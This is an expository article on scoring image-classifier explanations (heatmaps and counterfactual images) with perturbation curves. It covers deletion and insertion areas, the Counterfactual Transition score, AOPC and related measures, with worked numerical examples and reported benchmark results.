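# Perturbation curves for scoring explanations: insertion and deletion areas and the Counterfactual Transition score

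## Two kinds of explanation and the question the curves ask of them

A perturbation curve plots an image classifier's output as the image's pixels change a few at a time, in an order given by an explanation of the classifier. Researchers score the explanation by the area under the curve. They score two kinds of explanation this way: heatmaps, which mark the pixels that mattered to a classification, and counterfactual images, which are edited images meant to make the classifier choose a different class.

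The classifier is a function from pixels to class probabilities. ResNet50, a neural network used throughout this literature, takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. It returns 1,000 probabilities, one for each category of the ImageNet photo collection. For a photograph of a zebra on grass, it might return 0.95 for "zebra" and divide the remaining 0.05 among the other classes, one of which is "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. The network computes these probabilities through dozens of nonlinear steps, and nobody can tell why it returned 0.95 by inspecting its weights.

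### Heatmaps and counterfactual images

An attribution map, or heatmap, gives each pixel a number for how much it mattered to the classifier's output for one class. For the zebra photograph and the class "zebra", the numbers might be high on the striped flank and low on the grass. The same photograph has a different map for every class. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" is high on the one black sheep, which suggests where the mistake came from.

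Methods differ in how they compute pixel values. RISE, the method that gives that paper its name, needs no access to the network's internals. It covers the photograph with thousands of random masks (8,000 for ResNet50), records the class probability for each masked version, and averages the masks, weighting each by its probability. A pixel gets a high value if the probability tended to be high when that pixel was visible. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, uses the network's internals. It passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. The shares add up at least approximately to the output, and negative shares mark evidence against the class. Different methods produce different maps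 of the same photograph for the same classifier, so anyone who wants to rely on a map needs a way to choose between them.

A counterfactual image explains a classifier's decision by example. The classifier assigns the original photograph, called the query image, to the query class, here "zebra". Someone picks another class, the counterfactual class, and a program edits the photograph until the classifier assigns it to that class. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2024) illustrates its method by turning a zebra into a sorrel. A generative model, steered by ResNet50's output for "sorrel", repaints the area that the zebra occupies and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. The result is a brown horse in the same field. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) describes a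 more practical use, in which a photo booth rejects a client's ID photos and a counterfactual shows the client what to fix.

The heatmap shows only locations. A high value on the zebra's flank could be due to the stripes, the contrast or the outline of the belly, whereas the edited picture shows a plain brown coat where the stripes were. The edit also concerns two classes rather than one. *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022) gives a further reason to prefer counterfactuals, citing a user study in which heatmaps were less informative to people than similar training pictures. This support is indirect, since similar training pictures are not counterfactuals.

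### Faithfulness and agreement with people

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model's output depends on, regardless of how people judge it. Yet when Petsiuk and colleagues wrote their paper, most evaluations of heatmaps relied on human judgement or annotation. In the pointing game, for instance, a map scores a hit when its highest point falls inside a box that a person drew around the object.

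Petsiuk and colleagues object to the pointing game with the example of a car on a road. Suppose a classifier has learned that cars appear with roads, and outputs "car" largely because of the asphalt. A faithful heatmap then has high values on the road. Because the bounding box surrounds the car, the pointing game counts this map as a miss, and it would count an unfaithful map that peaked on the bonnet as a hit.

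*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reports a real case much like the hypothetical car. It compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with human-drawn boxes. One was a deep network, and the other was an older design built on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of an image's local details. Their average precision on boats was similar, at 77.2 percent for the network and 70.9 percent for the older model. The heatmaps showed the network's evidence mostly on the boats and the older model's mostly on the water below them.

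This reasoning is circular, because the evidence for the water is itself a heatmap, which could be wrong. Bach and colleagues had therefore checked the older model's maps first. They scrambled regions of each image in the order the map gave, and the classifier's score fell faster than it did with a random order. This check is a perturbation curve and requires no human annotation, although beating a random order is an easy test to pass.

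Evidence can also lie where there is no object. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 by the blank paper on its left side. In the paper on relevance propagation, Bach and colleagues found high values on such blank pixels, and when they altered those pixels, the network's output for the true digit dropped quickly. Scoring the heatmap against an outline of the pen stroke would have counted the same pixels as errors. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) write in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and need not match human intuition.

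Human annotation still has a limited use. Petsiuk and colleagues accept that if a classifier relies on objects, a good map should peak on the object. They also report pointing-game results, although on the PASCAL VOC photographs with ResNet50 their method's peak fell inside the object's box 88.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than for two other methods.

### Four properties of a counterfactual

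One trivial check on a counterfactual is to run the classifier on the edited image and see whether the class changed. Passing this check does not make the edit a good explanation, and Khorram and Li list further requirements.

- Validity: the classifier assigns the edited image to the counterfactual class. Over a batch of edits, the share that succeeds is the flip rate.
- Proximity: the total change is small. The usual measure is the mean absolute difference between the two images.
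- Sparsity: the edit changes few pixels or features.
- Realism: the edited image resembles the real images from which the classifier learned.

Khorram and Li add speed, and Jeanneret and colleagues add diversity, the ability to produce several different edits of one image. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual explanations, still scores the same four core properties, with realism renamed "plausibility".

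Proximity and sparsity are easy to confuse, and Jeanneret and colleagues discuss measures of both under a single heading, but the two can rank edits differently. Take an image of 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives a mean difference of 0.01 and changes all 100 pixels. Brightening four pixels by 0.5 each gives a mean difference of 0.02 but changes only those four. The first edit is better by proximity, and the second is better by sparsity. *FlowCF* (2026), which concerns tabular data, makes the same distinction: its proximity score measures how far the numerical values moved, and its sparsity scores measure what fraction of the features changed.

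The difference matters to anyone trying to interpret the edit. Sobieski and colleagues show a counterfactual from an earlier method that turns one bird, a jay, into another, a bulbul. The edit alters the head and feathers, the texture of the branch, and the copyright caption. The result is realistic and close to the original, but a viewer can't tell from it which of those changes changed the classifier's prediction. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, go further and report no proximity score. They argue that proximity "rewards the wrong thing", because many small changes scattered over an image score well but the user learns nothing from them.

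Adversarial images can be valid without being realistic. They carry a perturbation computed to fool the classifier, often one too faint for a person to notice. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such an image often satisfies both validity and proximity but fails to show which features would have to change. Khorram and Li's measurements on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, support part of this. A standard adversarial attack reached a validity of 0.998, against 0.999 for their own method. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is better when lower. The attack scored 203, their method 23, and a set of real digits 8. However, the attack's images were not close to the originals, with a mean difference of 0.229 against 0.072 for their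 method. A third method made the closest edits, at 0.016, but fewer than half of them reached the intended class.

The properties also trade off against one another. Jeanneret and colleagues ran two versions of their method on images of zebras and sorrels, editing each animal into the other. The version that tends to make sparser edits flipped the class in 47 percent of cases, and the version that makes broader edits flipped it in 81 percent. Sobieski and colleagues later achieved much higher flip rates on the same pair, but the rate still rose slightly with the editable area, from 94.7 percent with a tenth of the image editable to 99.7 percent with three tenths. Another setting also differed between those runs.

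It is harder to decide what should count as one change. Taking the stripes off a zebra alters thousands of pixels, but a person sees one change. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) counts changes as a person would, and asks that an edit ideally modify one concept. Bender and colleagues do the same, and measure sparsity on features such as hair colour. They also leave out the usual realism scores, because those apply to a set of images and not to a single explanation. Instead, like *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), they count how many of the flips also occur in a second, separately trained classifier, since a purely adversarial edit often fails to flip the second one.

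### A ranking that can fail a test

A heatmap ranks the pixels of an image from most to least important. A counterfactual also implies a ranking, based on how much the edit changed each pixel. This ranking comes from a change mask, which is the size of the difference between the query image and the edited image at each pixel, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The mask has the same form as a heatmap.

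Either ranking implies that the pixels at the top matter more to the classifier's output than those further down. Changing pixels in that order tests this. For a heatmap of the zebra, the tester removes the highest-ranked pixels first, or restores them first to an emptied image, and records the probability of "zebra". If the classifier relies on the stripes and the heatmap ranks them highest, the probability should collapse long before the removal reaches the grass. For a counterfactual, the tester copies pixels from the sorrel picture into the zebra picture, starting with the most altered, and records the probabilities of both classes. In a good result, the probability of "zebra" falls early and that of "sorrel" rises early.

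The curve depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map with the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at three pixels yields the same curve as one with 0.9, 0.89 and 0.1, though the two assign rather different importance to the middle pixel. Treating a fast-moving curve as evidence of a good explanation also assumes that the classifier's outputs for the partly altered images are meaningful. A zebra with half its stripes blanked out is an out-of-distribution image, one unlike those in the classifier's training set, and the output for it may be arbitrary.

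### From pixel flipping to the Counterfactual Transition score

Bach and colleagues first ran the test on handwritten digits, in their 2015 paper on relevance propagation. They coded white as −1 and black as 1, and "flipped" a pixel by reversing its sign. When they flipped the highest-ranked pixels first, the output for the true digit fell fast, and 3s turned into 8s. When they flipped pixels with relevance values near zero, it fell slowly. They also took a map for a wrong class and flipped the pixels that counted against that class. Partway through, the network classified 3s as 8s, but 4s on their way to 9 became noisy blobs, and the output for "9" rose only moderately. They saw that photographs would be harder because a pixel in a photograph has no natural opposite. A grey box can hide a flower, but it fails on a grey road because it looks too much like what it covers.

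Samek and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, adapted the procedure to photographs later that year and called it region perturbation. They replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, up to 100 blocks or 15.7 percent of the image, and averaged the drop in output over 5,040 images from each of three collections. Relevance propagation outperformed two older heatmap methods on all three. On one collection, maps from the older sensitivity method did worse than replacing blocks in random order.

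In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues turned the idea into the deletion and insertion scores, each reported as the area under its curve. Khorram and Li adapted it to counterfactuals in 2022. Earlier work had scored the mask from a counterfactual method as if it were an ordinary heatmap. Khorram and Li objected that heatmap tests track only the query class, not the class the edit is meant to produce, so their Counterfactual Transition (COUT) score tracks both.

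Starting with region perturbation, researchers introduced each of these tests in a paper where their own explanation method ranked first on it. This is common in machine learning and does not discredit the tests, but independent scrutiny came only afterwards. Others began using the tests before then. Jeanneret et al. and Sobieski et al. both report COUT, and *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) still reports it alongside the flip rate for sorrels and zebras.

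## Deletion and insertion curves, step by step

Petsiuk and colleagues give both tests as short algorithms in the appendix to their 2018 paper. Each takes a classifier, an image, a heatmap and the number N of pixels to change at a time. The tester needs only the classifier's output, so the same code works for any image classifier and any method of making heatmaps.

### The two algorithms

To compute a deletion score:

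1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability of the explained class. Call this value h₀.
2. Set the N highest-ranked pixels to zero, run the classifier again and record h₁.
3. Repeat with the next N pixels until every pixel is zero. The last value is hₙ.
4. Plot the values against the fraction of pixels changed, join the points with straight lines and measure the area underneath.

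To compute an insertion score:

1. Make a heavily blurred copy of the image, run the classifier on it and record h₀.
2. Copy the N highest-ranked pixels from the original into the blurred copy and record h₁.
3. Repeat until the copy is identical to the original.
4. Measure the area in the same way.

The tester records the score for the same class throughout. If the classifier's top prediction changes from "zebra" to "sorrel" halfway through deletion, the tester still records the score for "zebra".

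Between two neighbouring points, the line and the axis enclose a trapezoid. The n trapezoids add up to

area = (h₀/2 + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁ + hₙ/2) / n

The area is therefore an average of the recorded probabilities in which the first and last count half as much as the others. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write the insertion score in this form in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A low deletion area means the probability dropped early, and a high insertion area means it recovered early.

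A pixel set to zero in the deletion algorithm can be grey or black. Most networks receive an image after a normalisation step that subtracts an average colour, so a pixel set to zero after that step is grey. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), which uses the code from the RISE paper, describes its deleted pixels as grey. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) also replaced pixels with zeros, but their fully deleted image was black.

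### Why the two tests fill pixels differently

Petsiuk and colleagues considered several ways of removing a pixel and noted that any of them can add evidence that was not in the photograph. For example, if the tester restores an oval region of pixels on a plain canvas, the classifier may output "balloon" because of the outline, whatever the region shows. They chose a blurred canvas for insertion because it has little fine detail and leaves no sharp edge around the restored region. They also report that it gave higher scores for every heatmap method.

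For deletion, they used a constant colour because they wanted to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, and a flat colour hides more than a blur. When a small region is blurred, a good classifier can often fill in the lost detail from the surroundings and from the coarse colours that remain.

These reasons are sensible but not conclusive. The balloon problem affects deletion too, since zeroing an oval region leaves an oval hole with a sharp outline. Every method could score higher with the blurred start simply because the classifier already gives the class some probability on the blurred copy, so higher scores don't show that the test is better. The choice of fill can also change which heatmap scores best.

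### A four-pixel example

Take an image with four pixels, A to D, and change one pixel at a time. The classifier gives the intact image a probability of 0.9. With A set to zero the probability is 0.4, with A and B it is 0.2, and with A, B and C it is 0.1. It is also 0.1 for the empty image. A heatmap that ranks the pixels A, B, C, D therefore has a deletion area of

(0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.30

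A worse heatmap ranks the pixels in reverse order. Removing D leaves the probability unchanged, removing C as well lowers it to 0.8, and with only A left it is still 0.5. The area under the curve is 0.675.

For insertion, suppose the blurred copy has a probability of 0.2. Restoring A raises it to 0.6, then B to 0.8 and C to 0.9, where it stays. If the tester restores D first, the probability hardly moves until the end.

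| Test and ranking | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A B C D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, D C B A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Insertion, A B C D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7125 |
| Insertion, D C B A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3875 |

The ranking that starts with A scores better on both tests. The end points of each curve are the same for every heatmap, because they depend only on the intact image and the fill. Here they contribute 0.125 to the deletion area, so no ranking could score below 0.125. With hundreds of steps, their contribution is negligible.

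The blurred start matters because insertion is equivalent to deletion with the ranking reversed when both tests use the same fill. If insertion began from the all-zero image, restoring A, B, C and D would produce the same images as deleting D, C, B and A, in the opposite order. The insertion curve would be 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, and its area would be 0.675, the same as the deletion area of the reversed ranking.

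It is safer to read a deletion area as the average probability during the deletion than as a number of pixels. Hama and colleagues use the pixel reading for a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, saying that about 27 percent of the pixels have to be removed before the classifier completely fails to recognize the bird. This is exact only for a curve that stays at 1 until that point and then drops straight to 0. In the four-pixel example, the area is 0.30, but the probability is below one half after 25 percent of the pixels are removed and reaches its lowest value only at 75 percent.

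### What the area discards

In the four-pixel example, the drops along the better deletion curve were 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A heatmap with the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for A to D is closer to these drops than one with 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003, which puts nearly all the importance on A. Both heatmaps score 0.30 because the score depends only on the order of the pixels. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) adds that a score that doesn't depend on the values also can't measure how sparse the map is.

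The area also discards the shape of the curve. The deletion curves 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 both have an area of 0.30. In the second curve, the class score falls to 0.1 when the first pixel is removed, then rises to 0.5 when the second is removed. The second pixel may have been evidence against the class, or the half-empty image may have happened to resemble something else. Someone looking at the plot would see the rise and could investigate it, but the area doesn't reveal it. Averaging the areas over thousands of images hides such cases further.

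### Step size, ties, signs and logits

Two testers can follow the algorithms faithfully and still get different numbers for the same heatmap, because several choices remain open.

The step size N affects the area. If N is 2 in the four-pixel example, the good ranking gives 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and an area of 0.35. The reversed ranking gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and an area of 0.65. The gap shrinks from 0.375 to 0.30. With N at 4, both rankings score 0.5 because one step removes the whole image. Large steps shrink the gap because straight lines cut across the bends in the curve. This overstates the area of a curve that drops steeply and then levels off, and understates the area of one that stays high and then drops. Large steps also hide the order within each batch, so with N at 2, swapping A and B makes no difference.

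Smaller steps require more runs of the classifier. Changing one pixel at a time in a 224 by 224 image would take 50,176 runs, while changing N = 224 pixels at a time takes 224. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) changed 1.8 percent of the pixels at a time, which takes about 56 steps. Even fewer may be enough. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce heatmaps by optimising approximate deletion and insertion areas, and compares approximations with 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Results improved up to 16 steps and barely changed after that. However, these steps were used in training, and a test meant to separate two similar heatmaps may need more.

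A tester can also stop early. In the documentation for Xplique, a library of explanation methods, deel-ai warns that the number of steps and the maximum share of the image changed "may drastically change the score". It suggests lowering that maximum where the order of the unimportant pixels doesn't matter. Stopping the four-pixel deletion halfway raises the average from 0.30 to 0.475. Hama and colleagues prefer to run the substitution to the end, because every ordering then starts and ends at the same points and they can study the area between two curves.

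Ties also need a rule. Suppose a heatmap gives A and B the same value, and removing B alone leaves a probability of 0.7. If the software removes A first, the area is 0.30. If it removes B first, the curve is 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and the area is 0.375. Shanklin and colleagues assume a fixed rule for ties, which makes the score repeatable but still partly arbitrary.

This matters a lot for methods that produce masks, where nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1, but hardly at all for smooth heatmaps with few equal values. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), a paper on video classifiers, proves that the insertion area favours the larger of two such masks when both meet the paper's definition of faithfulness. According to the paper, the deletion area does not have this bias, and neither result carries over in the same form to continuous heatmaps.

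Negative attributions mark evidence against the class. deel-ai tells users not to take absolute values before running the tests, and *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) accordingly ranks by signed score. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) instead ranks each pixel by the largest absolute value among its three colour channels, so a pixel that counts strongly against "zebra" ranks near the top. Deleting that pixel should raise the probability of "zebra" and worsen the heatmap's score, even though the heatmap identified the pixel as evidence against the class.

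Finally, the tester must decide which output to record. Before a network returns probabilities, it computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of "zebra" can therefore change even when the zebra logit does not, because it also depends on the logits of the other classes. Petsiuk and colleagues recorded the probability, and *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* records the logit. Shanklin and colleagues allow either in their definition.

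Plotting the class's logit instead of its probability can change which heatmap scores better. Take a classifier with two classes and an image with a zebra logit of 6 and a sorrel logit of 2, so that the probability of "zebra" is 0.98. Deleting half the pixels in the order given by one heatmap changes the logits to 5 and 5, and the probability falls to 0.5. Deleting half in the order given by a second heatmap changes them to 3 and −1, and the probability stays at 0.98. The first heatmap does much better on probability, but the second does better on the zebra logit, because it lowers that logit to 3 rather than 5. Probability is suited to explaining why the classifier chose this class over the others, and the logit to explaining what raised this class's score. A logit area also has no fixed range, so it can't be compared with the areas in most papers.

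### The comparison of 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues used the two tests to compare RISE with three other methods on the ImageNet validation photographs, explaining the most probable class predicted by each of two networks, ResNet50 and the older VGG16. Grad-CAM combines a network's internal feature maps, weighting them by gradients of the class score. LIME divides the image into patches, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs; it used 1,000 samples per image. The sliding-window method covers one square of the image at a time and records how the output changes; the square was 64 by 64 pixels and moved 8 pixels at a time.

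| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, with RISE first. This agreement is reassuring, although the deletion test closely resembles the way RISE makes its maps, because both darken pixels to zero and record the class probability.

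The margins are harder to judge. RISE uses random masks, so Petsiuk and colleagues reported the standard deviation across three runs. For deletion on VGG16, the standard deviation was 0.0025 and RISE's lead over LIME was 0.0034. The deviation measures only the effect of the random masks, not how much the result would change with a different set of photographs. The other methods have no error figures.

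In the table, the insertion areas are better for ResNet50, but every deletion area is lower, and so better, for VGG16. The deletion results contradict Petsiuk and colleagues' statement that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect of the better classifier. A likely reason for the split is that ResNet50 generally keeps a higher probability on damaged images, which raises both areas. If so, the areas can compare heatmaps for one network but are weak evidence of which network has the better heatmaps.

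RISE did not keep its lead in every experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on 500 images from collections of bird and dog photographs, using a blurred fill for both tests. With ResNet-50 on the birds, RISE had an insertion area of 0.355 and Grad-CAM 0.364. Grad-CAM was also ahead on insertion for the dogs, while RISE kept a small lead on deletion for both collections. The photographs, trained networks and fill all differed from those behind the 2018 result, so these findings do not contradict it, but they limit how far it generalises.

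### How researchers run the tests in 2026

Some papers keep the original arrangement. *GRAPE* (2026) tests heatmaps on 200 chest X-rays of patients with active tuberculosis, replacing deleted pixels with the mean colour and starting insertion from a blurred image. Some of its deletion areas are above 0.92, which means the classifier stayed confident while most of the X-ray was deleted. *GRAPE* attributes this to the network's reliance on texture across the whole image and treats insertion as the more informative test. A simpler possibility is that the classifier also gives this class a high probability on a blank image. In either case, the deletion test could do little to distinguish a good heatmap from a poor one.

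Martino and Tschiatschek deal with this by rescaling the recorded probabilities. They subtract the fully blurred image's probability from each one, divide by the difference between the original and blurred images' probabilities, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. On the four-pixel deletion curves, with the empty image in place of the blurred one, this changes 0.30 to 0.25 and 0.675 to about 0.72. Apart from the effect of clipping, rescaling can't change which heatmap scores better on a single image. It can change the average over many images, because an image whose probability changed only slightly now counts as much as one whose probability fell sharply.

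Their experiment covers 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks (four sizes of ResNet, plus Inception-v3 and VGG-19). It compares two versions of their method with ten others. Both tests use a blurred fill. Each mean has a 95 percent bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the tested images and measuring how much the mean varies.

On ResNet-18, a rival method, BlurIG, had the best insertion area, at 0.563 ± 0.015. The simpler version of FRInGe followed at 0.541 ± 0.015, and the full version scored 0.492 ± 0.016. For deletion, the simpler version and BlurIG were nearly equal, at 0.095 and 0.096. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that BlurIG may benefit from the blurred fill because it builds its heatmaps by blurring. On another score, which accounts for attribution sizes, the full version of FRInGe beat all ten rivals in insertion on five of the six networks.

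The deletion intervals on ResNet-18 are about ±0.007, so with a sample of this size, such intervals could not have separated RISE from LIME on VGG16 in 2018. But checking whether intervals overlap is an insensitive way to compare methods tested on the same photographs, because some photographs are hard for every heatmap. Comparing two methods photograph by photograph removes that shared variation.

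Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, make such paired comparisons and correct for the number of comparisons. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve a network's output. They tested it on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, using only correctly classified images. They filled removed pixels with the mean colour and recorded the probability at 128 levels, up to 90 percent of the pixels.

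The main deletion test removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher area is better, the reverse of the 2018 convention. On ViT-B/16, SEAMS scored 68.1 out of 100 and the next method, DAVE, scored 61.9. The paired difference was 6.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.9 to 7.7. SEAMS also came first in the insertion test, with 64.9 against 57.7.

The insertion result adds little independent support beyond the deletion result, although Trędowicz and colleagues present the two tests as complementary. Both tests use the same fill, so insertion passes through much the same images as deletion in the opposite order, as in the four-pixel example. The two tests also agree on the first four places on ViT-B/16.

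Removing the most relevant pixels first gave a different result. In that test Trędowicz and colleagues filled the gaps by interpolating from neighbouring pixels, and a lower area was better. SEAMS came fourth of ten on ViT-B/16, with an area of 39.7 against 23.2 for the two best methods. The new fill may partly explain this, but the aim of SEAMS probably matters too. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, it tends to mark only one or a few, since those are enough for the network to keep its answer. The other strawberries remain after the tester deletes the marked ones, so the network may still give the same answer.

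## Other scores drawn from the same curves

Researchers compute several other scores from perturbation curves, most of which are simple algebraic variations on the deletion area. The oldest is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues introduced in 2015 along with region perturbation. Later scores subtract one curve from another, or rescale the outputs so that they are comparable across images and networks.

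### The area over the curve

AOPC is the average drop in the output from its starting value. If h₀ is the output for the intact image and h₁ to hₙ are the outputs after each removal, then for one image

AOPC = [(h₀ − h₀) + (h₀ − h₁) + … + (h₀ − hₙ)] / (n + 1)

and a higher value is better. Every term contains h₀, so the formula simplifies to the starting output minus the plain mean of the curve:

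AOPC = h₀ − (h₀ + h₁ + … + hₙ) / (n + 1)

In the four-pixel example, the better heatmap produced the outputs 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.34, so the AOPC is 0.9 − 0.34 = 0.56. The reversed ranking has a mean of 0.64 and an AOPC of 0.26.

Since the first and last outputs count only half in the deletion area D,

AOPC = h₀ − [nD + (h₀ + hₙ)/2] / (n + 1)

With D = 0.30 and n = 4, the fraction is (1.2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.34, as before. In a full run, only D depends on the heatmap, so AOPC ranks the heatmaps of an image in the same order as the deletion area does. The gaps between them are multiplied by n/(n + 1), which here reduces a gap of 0.375 to 0.30. With hundreds of steps, this factor is close to 1. Hama and colleagues make the same point about plain sums and trapezoids in general. Reporting both scores for the same full run therefore adds no new information.

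Deletion area and AOPC can disagree when the run stops early, because the last output then depends on the heatmap. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions because they cared about the highly relevant regions, not the order of the rest. Suppose a run stops after two steps, with outputs of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 for one heatmap and 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 for another. The first has the better deletion area, 0.525 against 0.5375, but the second has the better AOPC, 0.35 against 0.33. Random fills can also make the scores disagree, since the final output changes from one run to the next. Samek and colleagues repeated each run ten times to reduce this effect.

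*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines the score without the zero at the start and divides by n, which raises the earlier score from 0.56 to 0.70. This choice can't change a ranking on a single input, but it makes scores from different papers hard to compare when inputs are short.

### Removing pixels from both ends of the ranking

Samek and colleagues called their order "most relevant first", or MoRF. The main test of SEAMS used the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), in which a good heatmap keeps the output high.

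*Restricting the Flow* (2020) argues for running both the MoRF and LeRF tests, and credits the argument to earlier work by Ancona and colleagues. Neural networks can react strongly to subtle changes in an image, so replacing a tile may lower the output even if the tile contained nothing meaningful. A heatmap gets a better MoRF score for finding such tiles, whereas it gets a better LeRF score for finding regions that are sufficient for the classification.

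The paper combines the two by taking the area between the curves, which later work calls the degradation score. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) writes it as a mean of differences. With lᵢ for the output after i removals in LeRF order and mᵢ for the output after i removals in MoRF order,

degradation score = [(l₁ − m₁) + (l₂ − m₂) + … + (lₙ − mₙ)] / n

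For the better heatmap of the four-pixel image, the differences are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the score is 0.375. The reversed heatmap scores −0.375. The score lies between −1 and 1 when the outputs are probabilities.

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever doesn't depend on the ranking. If a network's output stays high no matter which pixels are removed first, both curves stay high and the gap between them is small. A random ranking separates the curves only by chance, so its expected score is zero. In *Restricting the Flow*, random heatmaps scored 0.000 on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with both 8×8 and 14×14 pixel tiles. The deletion area lacks this fixed baseline because its value for a random ranking varies with the image and the network.

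The subtraction only partly corrects for tiles whose removal merely disrupts the network. Suppose a heatmap ranks one such background tile first and then ranks the object correctly. The heatmap gains in both runs, because removing the tile lowers the MoRF curve at the first step, while in the LeRF run the tile stays in place until the end. The LeRF run lowers the heatmap's score only if the heatmap ranks so many of these tiles highly that parts of the object are removed early.

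*Restricting the Flow* used the score to test its own method, which adds noise inside the network to find regions the network doesn't need. On ResNet-50 with the smaller tiles, the best version of the method scored 0.573 and the strongest rival, Guided Grad-CAM, scored 0.565. With the larger tiles, Guided Grad-CAM led, 0.577 to 0.573. The new method led more clearly on VGG-16, but its settings had been tuned to this same score, so small leads mean little. The comparison is more informative about weak methods such as plain gradient maps, which scored between 0.001 and 0.005, barely better than random.

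A related score subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. The subtraction is meant to cancel a network's general tolerance of damaged images, which raises both areas. If both tests use the same fill, insertion is deletion with the ranking reversed, so the difference equals the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves and is also called symmetric relevance gain. The equality fails if insertion starts from a blurred image and deletion ends at a blank one, as in the original tests.

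| Score on the four-pixel image | Ranking A B C D | Ranking D C B A |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | 0.30 | 0.675 |
| AOPC | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Area between LeRF and MoRF curves | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Insertion area (blurred start) minus deletion area | 0.4125 | −0.2875 |

In the last row, the scores of a ranking and its reverse average 0.0625 rather than zero. Starting from a blurred image raises every heatmap's score slightly, so a positive score no longer means that a heatmap beats a random one.

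Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area is an unreliable way to compare networks. In the 2018 comparison of RISE with three other methods, the insertion areas were better for ResNet50 and the deletion areas were better for VGG16. The difference is higher for ResNet50 with all four methods; for RISE it is 0.619, against 0.568 for VGG16. But a network that gives the class a higher probability on the full image has more room between its curves, and the difference would be larger for that reason alone.

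### Why raw scores don't carry over to other images and models

On a second image, the network could be half as confident throughout as on the earlier four-pixel image, with outputs of 0.45, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The two heatmaps are equally good in that each removal destroys the same share of the output. Yet the second image has a deletion area of 0.15 instead of 0.30, which looks better, and an AOPC of 0.28 instead of 0.56, which looks worse. The two scores agree on any one image, but they contradict each other here. When the proportional drops are the same, a higher starting output raises both scores, and a higher value is better for AOPC but worse for the deletion area.

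This affects two results from Samek and colleagues. They found higher AOPC on ImageNet photographs than on two collections of scenes, and attributed the difference to the scenes being more cluttered. However, a different network classified the ImageNet photographs, and its starting outputs may also have differed. They also measured AOPC at several points while training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They found that AOPC correlated with the network's performance, and suggested that it might help to assess a network without labelled images. Training usually makes a network more confident, so some of the correlation could come from h₀ rather than from better heatmaps.

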